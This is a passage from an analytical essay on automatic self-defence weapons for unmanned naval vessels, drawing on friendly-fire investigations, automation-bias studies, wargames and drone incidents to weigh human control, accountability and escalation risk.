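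Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the events using the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, went down for about three hours that evening. The *Gettysburg*'s crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". The ship then identified them as anti-ship missiles and fired one missile at each within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile reached them, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

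The friend-or-foe system would normally have identified both jets, but it had been failing intermittently for weeks. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch didn't know that the friend-or-foe system wasn't working that night. They therefore had reason to treat a missing reply as a warning sign, which they could have disregarded if they had known about the failure.

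The events that followed provide the clearest evidence here about intervention. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. The investigation describes calls to cease fire that the *Gettysburg*'s crew ignored or didn't hear. The ship targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

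The Navy blamed poor preparation as well as equipment. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. An operator working alone at a console ashore would have no crewmate to speak up.

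A senior officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe fault affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. Unmanned vessels running identical software could also share a fault, and fewer people would be in a position to notice it.

### Friendly fire in 2026

Two shootdowns in early 2026 are less well documented. In late February the US military used a laser to destroy a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, that turned out to belong to the American border agency. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. According to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*, the border agency hadn't told the Pentagon that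 its drone would be there, and the same laser system had recently targeted a party balloon mistaken for a cartel's drone.

Neither account mentions an automatic firing mode. More time at the screen might not have helped the laser's operators, because the information they needed was in another agency's flight plan. The patrol vessel's supervisor could be in the same position if a friendly navy or coastguard sent a fast boat through the area unannounced.

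Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, local time, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean ground-launched missiles. But unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected a crewed Kuwaiti fighter. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cited a similar Wall Street Journal report, which TWZ could not confirm, and noted that the damage to one jet was consistent with an air attack.

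If the sources are right, a pilot close enough to fire on three large, distinctive friendly aircraft still misidentified them. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that even a missing friend-or-foe signal would not have justified shooting, because merely flying does not show hostile intent. The incident is poor evidence about automated ground defences until investigators publish a cause.

### Where the errors arose

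The four investigated shootdowns were caused partly by the equipment, partly by the crews and partly by how designers and trainers had combined the two.

| Aircraft | Equipment | Crew | How the two were joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No fault found in the tracking data | Reported a climbing aircraft as descending | Altitude trend hard to see; code read from the wrong place |
| Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria too broad; jet's friend-or-foe equipment probably failed | Fired when waiting might have corrected the label | Training to trust the system; poor link to headquarters |
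| F/A-18, 2003 | False ballistic-missile track | Readied launchers without intending to fire | Automatic mode made that order an order to fire |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Faulty friend-or-foe system and data network | Misidentified the jets; slow to order a cease-fire | Watch team didn't know what had failed |

Replacing the crew would have removed the entries in the third column, but not the false track or the broad criteria. Better software would have helped both Patriot units but done little for the *Vincennes*. The argument about supervision depends on the last column, because a supervisor can correct a machine only with information the machine hasn't already corrupted.

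These cases are all failures, which makes them good evidence of how supervision breaks down but very weak evidence of how often it does. When an operator correctly stops an engagement, there is usually no wreckage and no published inquiry, so nobody outside the armed forces can work out how often a veto succeeds.

### Why supervisors stop checking

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades when the Army asked him to study its crews after the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* he traced their uncritical trust in the system to two of the Army's decisions. It had automated one function after another without designing a workable job for the people who were left, and it had trained them through routine drills. These drills taught crews the correct response to expected situations but not how to recognise when the computer was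 wrong.

Hawley thinks people are badly suited to monitoring a reliable machine for hours and then taking over at the hardest moment. An operator who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one will accept nearly all of them. With such operators, he argues, Patriot is in effect fully automatic whichever mode the crew has selected. His remedy is much longer training on unusual and ambiguous cases, which would offset some of the reduction in staff that makes automation attractive.

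Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who compiled the catalogue of 28 air-defence systems, extended the argument beyond Patriot in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) by studying the history of these systems and several disasters, including those of 1988 and 2003. They found that operators had gradually changed from active controllers into passive supervisors who had to judge complex processes they couldn't fully follow, stay alert with little to do, and act within seconds. This reduced role came to look normal as armed forces built, bought and used the systems, without any government announcing it as a new standard of human control.

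That helps explain why officials can describe an automatic gun on an unmanned vessel as a modest extension of current practice. Bode and Watts are persuasive about how the practice spread, but less so about how much control operators have in ordinary use, because the disasters that left a detailed record are unlikely to be typical.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with a sample of 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants identified aircraft in images as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers.

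People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little experience tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short familiarisation course could make a supervisor more likely to over-rely on the AI. But the researchers didn't assign people their level of knowledge, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public, and no ship was at risk during the study.

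In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which a total of 558 people on a simulated drone mission decided whether briefly shown targets were enemies or civilians and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy dropped sharply. It was reasonable to take advice because the targets were hard to remember, but the robot's advice was worthless because it was random.

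Both experiments predate the latest AI systems, and neither used trained operators. The *Gettysburg* investigation is newer and concerns professionals, but its findings aren't a clear example of automation bias. The captain and his team relied on a false belief that their equipment was working. Nobody had told them about the fault, so they could have held that belief no matter how sceptical they were of the computer's recommendations.

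### Approval, veto or judgement beforehand

Advocates of human control disagree about when human judgement should happen. An operator can approve each shot, watch and veto, or set limits before the vessel sails. For an unmanned vehicle, these options differ most in what happens when the link to the operator fails.

| Form of control | What the person does | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Selects each target | Gun holds fire, except at a target already selected |
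| Veto | Watches and stops bad engagements | Gun has to hold fire, or it fires unsupervised |
| Limits set beforehand | Restricts targets, area and time | Gun keeps working until the limits expire |
| Meaningful human command | Sets the purpose, constraints and acceptable risk | Machine keeps acting on those orders |

Requiring an operator's approval before firing gives an innocent boat the best protection, provided the operator has the time and information to decide. But an adversary who jams the link may be able to capture the unmanned vessel, unless measures that need no decision to shoot prevent it.

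A veto, often presented as a compromise, takes as long as an approval, so a supervisor who has no time to approve a shot has no time to veto it either. A veto has some value against a long series of attacks, because an operator who sees an early mistake can prevent later ones. On the *Gettysburg*, however, even the second missile launched before anybody acted. The 2023 American directive is less clear than the 2012 version about what an unsupervised gun should do if its link to the operator fails.

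When a missile will arrive in 18 seconds, people can exercise judgement only by setting limits beforehand. But the assumptions behind those limits can go out of date, and nobody can tell a vessel out of contact that a ceasefire began an hour ago. One sensible arrangement would let the patrol vessel keep firing at missiles for a fixed period after losing contact, but not fire its gun at boats.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the idea of control altogether. They argue that "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners favour, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their alternative borrows from mission command, a tradition dating back to the Prussian army. Under mission command, a leader explains the purpose of an operation, sets the constraints and the acceptable level of risk, and trusts subordinates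 to work out how to achieve that purpose.

Part of this applies well to the patrol vessel. The commander, not a programmer, should set the level of acceptable risk, which is close to the firing threshold calculated earlier. Having to state that level would at least make the commander decide how many fishermen's lives to risk to protect the vessel.

The purpose is harder to translate. A lieutenant can use the order "Don't let anyone take the vessel, and don't start a fight", knowing that avoiding a fight matters more on the day of a summit. Somebody has to work out that trade-off in advance for software. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty by answering both "Yes" and "No" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. The Australian doctrine they draw on also makes the commander responsible for shared understanding. Experienced people on the *Gettysburg*,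 who had spent seven of 45 days with their strike group, didn't have enough shared understanding.

Command is a reasonable description of what a person can still do when a vehicle is out of contact. But the vehicle lacks a human subordinate's judgement, so control would still depend mostly on strict limits on targets, area and time.

### Who answers for a wrongful engagement

After a wrongful shot, people may want someone to be punished, to pay compensation, or to explain what went wrong. The law treats these demands separately, and the precedent from crewed ships isn't encouraging.

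The Pentagon took no disciplinary action against Captain Rogers. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Relatives had also sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed that case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that the law didn't allow such claims over combat, even when the people killed were civilians mistaken for an enemy.

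The court treated the hostilities in the Gulf as a "time of war" although Congress hadn't declared war. A single shot at a boat during a tense peace might not qualify, which would leave the patrol vessel's owner or manufacturer more exposed to liability. No court has had to decide this for an autonomous gun.

Criminal punishment usually requires a guilty mind, and a machine has no intentions. *Warfare* describes the worry that this creates an accountability gap, but argues that the human operator who chose to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame than a tool. That is right, but the operator isn't always guilty of a crime. Someone who switches on a gun knowing that it will kill fishermen can be, but someone who reasonably trusted a tested system usually isn't, just as a gunner who makes an honest and reasonable mistake isn't. A commander's liability for subordinates' crimes doesn't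 fill the gap either, because it depends on a subordinate having committed one.

Discipline is easier to impose, and it tends to fall on the person closest to the decision to fire. The Navy relieved the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, about a month after the shootdown. Its investigation found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk.

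The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is built to collapse, for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A supervisor with ten vessels to watch and seven seconds to act would be an obvious example. If the Navy wants to hold such a person responsible for the gun's fire, it has to give them enough time, information and authority to stop it. Otherwise responsibility belongs with the commander who activated the automatic mode, the officers who set its criteria, or the officials who accepted its testing.

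In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a technical way to keep those people identifiable. A register would tie each AI system to a named legal person, and software would check the system's authority whenever it acted. Their definition of an AI system is broad enough to include autonomous weapons. They also argue from negligence law that an owner can't escape liability because a system is unpredictable, since that unpredictability is part of the risk the owner could foresee.

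The second point is more useful here, at least outside combat. A register could identify the commander who authorised the patrol vessel's automatic mode, but it would not show whether the commander had been careless. A court or inquiry would still need to know what the sensors recorded, which criteria were in force and what the supervisor could see.

Machines have an advantage as a source of evidence about what happened. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had harmed an innocent person. Loyalty to comrades does not affect a weapon's log, and the Aegis recordings contradicted the *Vincennes*'s crew. But the owner decides who may read the log. In the public version of the *Gettysburg* investigation, the Navy redacted the names of those responsible and any punishments. A senior officer told reporters that he felt no obligation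 to publish those results "to the world".

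## How automated self-defence could start or widen a conflict

Suppose the patrol vessel sinks the approaching boat and kills six members of a foreign navy. An inquiry into the wrongful shot would take months, but the sailors' government may respond within hours. Both governments may want to avoid a war and sincerely believe that they were defending themselves. If the fighting still spreads, strategists call it inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens through deliberate acts whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw or intended.

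### Four routes to escalation

An automated system could fire in response to a false alarm. Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, recounts how an American early-warning system in the mid-1950s mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet attack. Officers had time to doubt that warning, but an automatic gun leaves much less time, and a supervisor's veto may come too late. The commander who decides whether to switch on the automatic mode is therefore best placed to prevent a wrongful shot. After the shot, political leaders can still prevent a wider conflict by admitting the mistake before the other side retaliates.

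Someone may also cause a false alarm on purpose. Leys imagines the Palestinian group Hamas putting a targeting radar on a school roof so that an Israeli Harpy, a drone that hunts for radars, attacks the school. A militia that wanted two navies to fight could try to provoke an unmanned vessel in a similar way. Leaders would then have to hold back until they knew who was responsible, which would be hard if sailors had died.

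A weapon can also respond correctly to a probe that the other side thought harmless. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The submarine's officers had heard nothing from their commanders for two days and believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, which the Americans didn't know about. In Leys's account, the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch because he didn't think the Americans were attacking.

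Suppose that a foreign coastguard usually comes within 300 metres of passing ships to read their names, and that the patrol vessel's gun fires at boats that come within 500 metres. The gun could kill the coastguard's crew while working as designed. A better sensor would not help, because both sides already know where the boat is. The officer who sets the firing distance could prevent the deaths by finding out how the coastguard normally behaves and telling the coastguard how close its boats can come. The supervisor might also recognise the routine in the four minutes before the boat arrives.

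Two automated systems could react to each other faster than anyone could follow. Leys compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading programs drove the Dow Jones share index down about 10% in minutes. He also mentions a book about flies that two sellers' pricing programs drove up to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other at about 1.2706 times the first's, so each full round raised both prices by about 27%.

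Weapons could follow the same pattern. If one side answers with *a* times the force it receives and the other with *b* times, each round multiplies the force by *ab*, and the exchange grows whenever *ab* is greater than 1. With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 1.3, the exchange would be about 23 times as intense after 20 rounds. Real force can't be reduced to a single number, and a small vessel soon runs out of ammunition. But the American rules of engagement allow a response more intense than the threat, so a ratio above 1 can be lawful. A navy also can't tell whether its rule is moderate enough without knowing the other side's, and Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, points out that rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms.

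People would have to prepare in advance a way to stop such an exchange. In the 2010 crash, an automatic five-second pause in trading on a Chicago market was enough for prices to start recovering. A limit on the number of engagements could similarly pause a weapon until an operator renewed its authority to fire. A pause would not reverse damage already done, such as the sinking of a boat, whereas markets were able to cancel many of the worst trades after the crash.

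Finally, leaders may send machines where they wouldn't send crews. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, called this a moral hazard in a talk at Boston University, according to the university's account, *The Remote Revolution*. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which players used robotic vehicles as armed scouts. The game was set in a battle, so it is weak evidence about peacetime patrols, but the attraction of risking a robot first is similar.

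Every extra patrol creates more chances for a false alarm, a misread probe or a clash between machines. Leaders approve patrols days or weeks ahead, so they have plenty of time to decide against them, but they may see little reason to when none of their own people are in danger.

### How rare errors accumulate

A weapon can be very reliable in each encounter and still be likely to fire wrongly at some point. If the chance of a wrongful engagement is *q* in each encounter, and the encounters are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in *N* encounters is

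1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If systems make one wrongful engagement per 10,000 encounters on average, the chance of at least one in 10,000 encounters is about 63%. Fifty patrol vessels that each meet two boats a day would have that many encounters in 100 days.

| Encounters | Time for 50 vessels | Chance of at least one error, at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 days | 10% | 1% |
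| 10,000 | 100 days | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 300 days | 95% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 days | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A weapon ten times as reliable therefore takes ten times as long to reach the same risk. This problem arises from the size of the fleet and the length of its patrols, unlike the base-rate problem described earlier, which concerns how far to trust a single alarm.

Vessels that share software can make the same error at the same time. Suppose that errors come in batches of ten, because a faulty update reaches ten vessels or the same glare affects all their cameras. If the average is still one error per 10,000 encounters, the chance of any error in 10,000 encounters falls from 63%, the figure for independent errors, to about 10%. But when errors do happen, the fleet fires on ten boats. A rival might accept one shooting as an accident, but ten on the same afternoon would look like an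 ordered attack.

An error rate measured in normal conditions will probably be too low for a crisis, when boats come closer and behave more strangely, and some crews may be trying to provoke a reaction. The owner would probably switch the guns off after the first wrongful engagement, so the formula is better at estimating the chance of a first error than at predicting how many more will follow.

Most wrongful engagements wouldn't start a war, but nobody knows what proportion would. If one in 50 did, and one encounter in 10,000 led to a wrongful engagement, the chance of war over 10,000 encounters would be about 2%, assuming errors are independent. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran did not go to war with the United States, and it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq within weeks. But Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting, and a stronger state might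 have retaliated.

### What theorists expect

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) used Cold War history and experience with remotely controlled systems to predict that autonomous weapons would spread, start an arms race and make crises less stable. A crisis is unstable when each side would gain by shooting first and knows that the other would too. A commander who fears a very fast attack has a reason to switch on an automatic mode early, and the other side may see that as preparation to attack.

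The argument that automated self-defence could start or widen a conflict is stronger for weapons that can attack across long distances than for a gun protecting one vessel. A short-range interceptor can make a crisis more stable, because it reduces what an enemy gains by firing first. But the launcher planned for the US Navy's MASC craft could hold both kinds of weapon, and a rival would find it hard to tell which the vessel was about to use.

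*When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, concentrates on how autonomous weapons can speed up operations and reduce human control over decisions in battle. These two dangers do not always occur together. A Phalanx gun reacts in seconds, but its commander can keep control by turning it on for only ten minutes. An unmanned vessel out of contact for a week may move slowly yet leave its commander with very little control. In the patrol vessel's encounter with the boat, the loss of control is the greater concern.

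In a passage that Leys quotes, Scharre warns that a robot limited to self-defence "could still end up firing in situations where humans wished it hadn't", and that tensions would be hard to calm if people died. He also expects countries that normally avoid autonomous weapons to be more willing to deploy them in a crisis, to protect their soldiers. If he is right, more of these weapons will be in use during crises, when their errors would do the most harm.

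Leys notes that the International Court of Justice applies a "strict and objective" test of necessity in self-defence. A state whose gun fired at an imaginary attack would therefore have broken the law, even if the mistake was reasonable. The other side would then be the victim in law, which could increase public pressure there to retaliate.

Leys sees one way a machine's involvement could help avoid a fight. A government could blame a technical fault and pay compensation without admitting hostile intent, and the other government could accept this without looking weak. Trump offered Iran a similar way out in 2019 by suggesting that a "loose and stupid" officer had shot down the American Global Hawk. But the excuse works only if both governments want to avoid a fight. It also becomes less believable with each use, and a government could use it to disguise a deliberate attack.

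Automated self-defence could also lead to nuclear escalation. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that military AI outside nuclear weapons could shorten the time for decisions and so increase the risk of miscalculation in a crisis. It could also threaten a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. For example, if an unmanned vessel was following missile submarines and its automatic defences fired on an escort trying to chase it away, the submarines' owner might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

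*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) imagines border drones whose automatic counterattacks escalate into a war that kills almost everyone. The scenario is speculative and gives no evidence about today's weapons. But it is believable, on a smaller scale, that leaders would make the automatic firing rules more aggressive to look tough, and then be unable to relax them without looking weak.

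### RAND's wargame

No publicly known crisis has started or escalated because an unmanned vehicle fired automatically, so wargames provide much of the evidence. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes one run by RAND, an American research institute. The game was set in a future where China dominated East Asia, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

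Junichi Fukuda, a Japanese security analyst, describes the moves in the game in detail. After an American cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, the United States and Japan held an exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China at first only watched. A Chinese AI system then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American players couldn't work out why.

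When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of the unmanned ones. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China answered with a large missile attack that killed people in the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

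Yuna Wong, the RAND study's lead author, had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she recalls that the first human deaths raised tensions and changed the game.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but Fukuda's account offers little evidence of this. He stresses that the Americans misunderstood the blockade and that the Chinese side saw attacks on machines as low-stakes. Only equipment had been lost until the allies decided to sink the submarine, which led to deaths. The automatic missile defences were the game's closest equivalent to the patrol vessel's gun. They provoked nothing, but China kept its distance from them, so this doesn't show that they were safe.

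Fukuda reports RAND's reasoning that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can intervene and losses hurt less. It is most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. A patrol vessel with an automatic gun puts the crew of an opposing boat in this second situation, since a machine decides whether to fire on them.

The players also used autonomous settings to signal resolve. This is a doubtful way to do so, because a rival can't see a change in a destroyer's software as it can see the ship leave port. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

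The game was exploratory and covered one scenario, and other players might have behaved differently. It shows how a series of understandable decisions can lead to war, but it cannot be used to estimate how often that would happen. RAND recommended playing more scenarios.

### Evidence that drones calm a crisis

If nobody dies when a drone is lost, its owner has less reason to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this in *Wargame of Drones* with 28 people who had military experience, divided at random into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a plane whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

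All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams joked about their loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Both groups mostly discussed the more practical question of how to deter further attacks without starting a war.

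Even with only seven teams, the result is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that they were exactly the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

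The experiments are limited evidence of how governments would behave. The participants had military backgrounds and responded to a written scenario, not an opposing team. They also faced only a single loss, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could exhaust a state's patience. One of the drone teams planned to send fighters to escort later drone flights, which would put pilots back in danger.

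Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected little retaliation. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he brings the findings together and argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. They reduce the total risk of escalation only if the second effect outweighs the first. To take invented numbers, ten incidents with crewed aircraft, each with a 2% chance of escalating, give about an 18% chance that at least one escalates. Forty incidents with drones at 0.5% each give about the same chance.

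### Three drones and a jet

Real incidents mostly fit Lin-Greenberg's argument. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Although a pilot had died, Russia didn't attack Turkey itself, and the two countries did not go to war.

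After Iran shot down the American Global Hawk on 20 June 2019, President Trump called off the planned strikes. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a death would have made a big difference. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) also attributes his restraint to the drone having no crew. An Iranian commander claimed that a crewed American patrol aircraft had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to fire on it. If that is true, both governments treated an attack on a machine as less serious than an attack on people.

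The incident didn't start a war by itself, but American officials later cited it among their grievances when they defended the killing of General Soleimani.

Two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one struck its propeller, and the remote crew had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. The two countries' defence chiefs spoke by telephone the next day, and the Americans released the drone's video on 16 March. The United States kept flying drones in the region and did not retaliate with force.

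In all three drone incidents, the owner lost a machine and had time to choose a response. The drones also did not shoot back.

### When the drone shoots back

If the Reaper over the Black Sea had carried an air-to-air missile with an automatic mode that treated a very close, fast approach as an attack, it might have killed a Russian pilot who had not fired. The United States would have called this the defence of an American aircraft in international airspace. Russia could have blamed an American machine for the pilot's death, during a war in which the United States was already arming Ukraine.

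Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that a state might retaliate if a drone killed its crew. It would be in the same position as the three teams that all recommended strikes, and would have no obvious reason to hold back just because a drone killed them. It might even be angrier, because the drone's owner had risked nobody. The calmer response to lost drones is therefore weak support for arming them. That response was to people attacking drones, and an armed drone that fires automatically could kill people.

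A fatal incident does not necessarily lead to war, and governments often find reasons to avoid one. Russia's response to Turkey stayed limited after a pilot's death. In 1969 the United States sent a large naval force to the area after North Korea shot down a reconnaissance aircraft and killed 31 Americans, but it did not strike North Korea. A state may find it harder to complain if its sailors were firing at the drone when they were killed. The danger of escalation is greatest when the sailors killed were only shadowing the drone, inspecting it or trying to tow it away, as the Iranians did with the Saildrones in 2022.

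Automatic self-defence could also prevent deaths by deterring an attack. A pilot might not have flown so close to the Reaper if it could have fired. But an adversary who still wanted to remove the drone could attack from farther away or with a larger force. Players in RAND's wargame found crewed forces better for deterrence, which suggests that having people present shows commitment in a way that an automatic gun might not.

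*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a more relevant wargame, in which 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. An American weapon set to fire automatically misfired and killed Chinese personnel. The researchers compared the experts' choices with those of language models playing the same game, and found broad agreement but significant differences in particular actions. Because the experiment was designed to compare people with software, it is better evidence about military advice than about how China would respond to the deaths. The models are also several generations old.

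CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from early 2023 that varied what players knew about a rival's AI. This design can show whether beliefs about a rival's technology change decisions, but it doesn't test what happens after an unmanned vehicle kills somebody, and that remains the most important gap in this research.

### Incident agreements and peacetime limits

The United States and the Soviet Union reduced dangerous encounters between their navies through the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. They promised not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships, to use agreed signals, and to discuss incidents at regular meetings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning. This agreement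 could build on the maritime talks that the United States and China already hold.

The 1972 agreement worked partly because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. A promise to keep an automatic mode switched off in peacetime is much harder to check. Rivals might find it easier to agree on visible behaviour, such as keeping an unmanned vessel's gun pointed away from other ships. They could also agree on a light or radio signal to indicate that automatic fire was on. This would warn an innocent crew, but it would also show an attacker when automatic fire was off.

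Keep-out distances are also hard to set. The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement didn't fix a minimum distance between ships. In 2020, after Iranian boats had harassed American warships in the Persian Gulf, the US Navy announced that it might treat armed vessels within 100 metres as a threat. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers that distance in about five seconds. A distance of 1,000 metres would give an operator almost 50 seconds, but other countries would object to an exclusion zone that large around an unmanned vessel wherever it went.

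A spoken warning is easy to give, but it works only if the other crew can hear and understand it. The *Vincennes* sent several warnings that never reached the right people in a useful form. A warning from an unmanned vessel should also make clear that nobody is aboard, since a foreign crew may otherwise come closer to try to get a response by waving or shouting.

Leys proposes building limits into the weapons. In a crisis, a swarm of drones would have to take the first hit before firing back, unless people were in danger. A radio system that works through heavy interference would signal to weapons whether a war was still going on. If a weapon received no signal for a set period, such as 72 hours, it would return to its peacetime rules. Each weapon would also have to send its data to another system before firing, so that investigators could check what it had detected.

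The rule about absorbing the first blow makes sense for a swarm that can lose 5% or 10% of its drones and continue. It would be much less attractive for a single patrol vessel, which might not survive it, although the vessel could still fire at incoming missiles if the rule restricted only fire at people. The 72-hour limit would prevent a vessel from hunting enemy ships long after a ceasefire began, but not during the ceasefire's first three days.

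Few of these measures have official backing. The 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea is voluntary and was written mainly for crewed ships. Sixty countries have endorsed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, but it isn't binding, and neither China nor Russia was among its early supporters. The Straits Times reports that security experts from China and the United States have called for guardrails on military AI. No public agreement between rival powers sets keep-out distances for unmanned vehicles or limits their automatic modes in peacetime.

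One country could adopt such limits alone. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop game, run by the think tank CNAS and the Hoover Institution at Stanford, about avoiding collisions and clashes with Chinese drones and unmanned vessels. The expert players found the existing air and sea rules inadequate for uncrewed vehicles. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to, or agreed to them and then broke them.

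In the simple model of two weapons firing back at each other, the exchange grows only while the product of the two sides' response ratios, *ab*, is greater than 1, so either side can stop it by making its own response small enough. A navy that kept its unmanned vessels from automatically returning fire at crewed boats would set its own ratio to zero in those encounters, whatever the other side's software did, but it would lose some vessels as a result.
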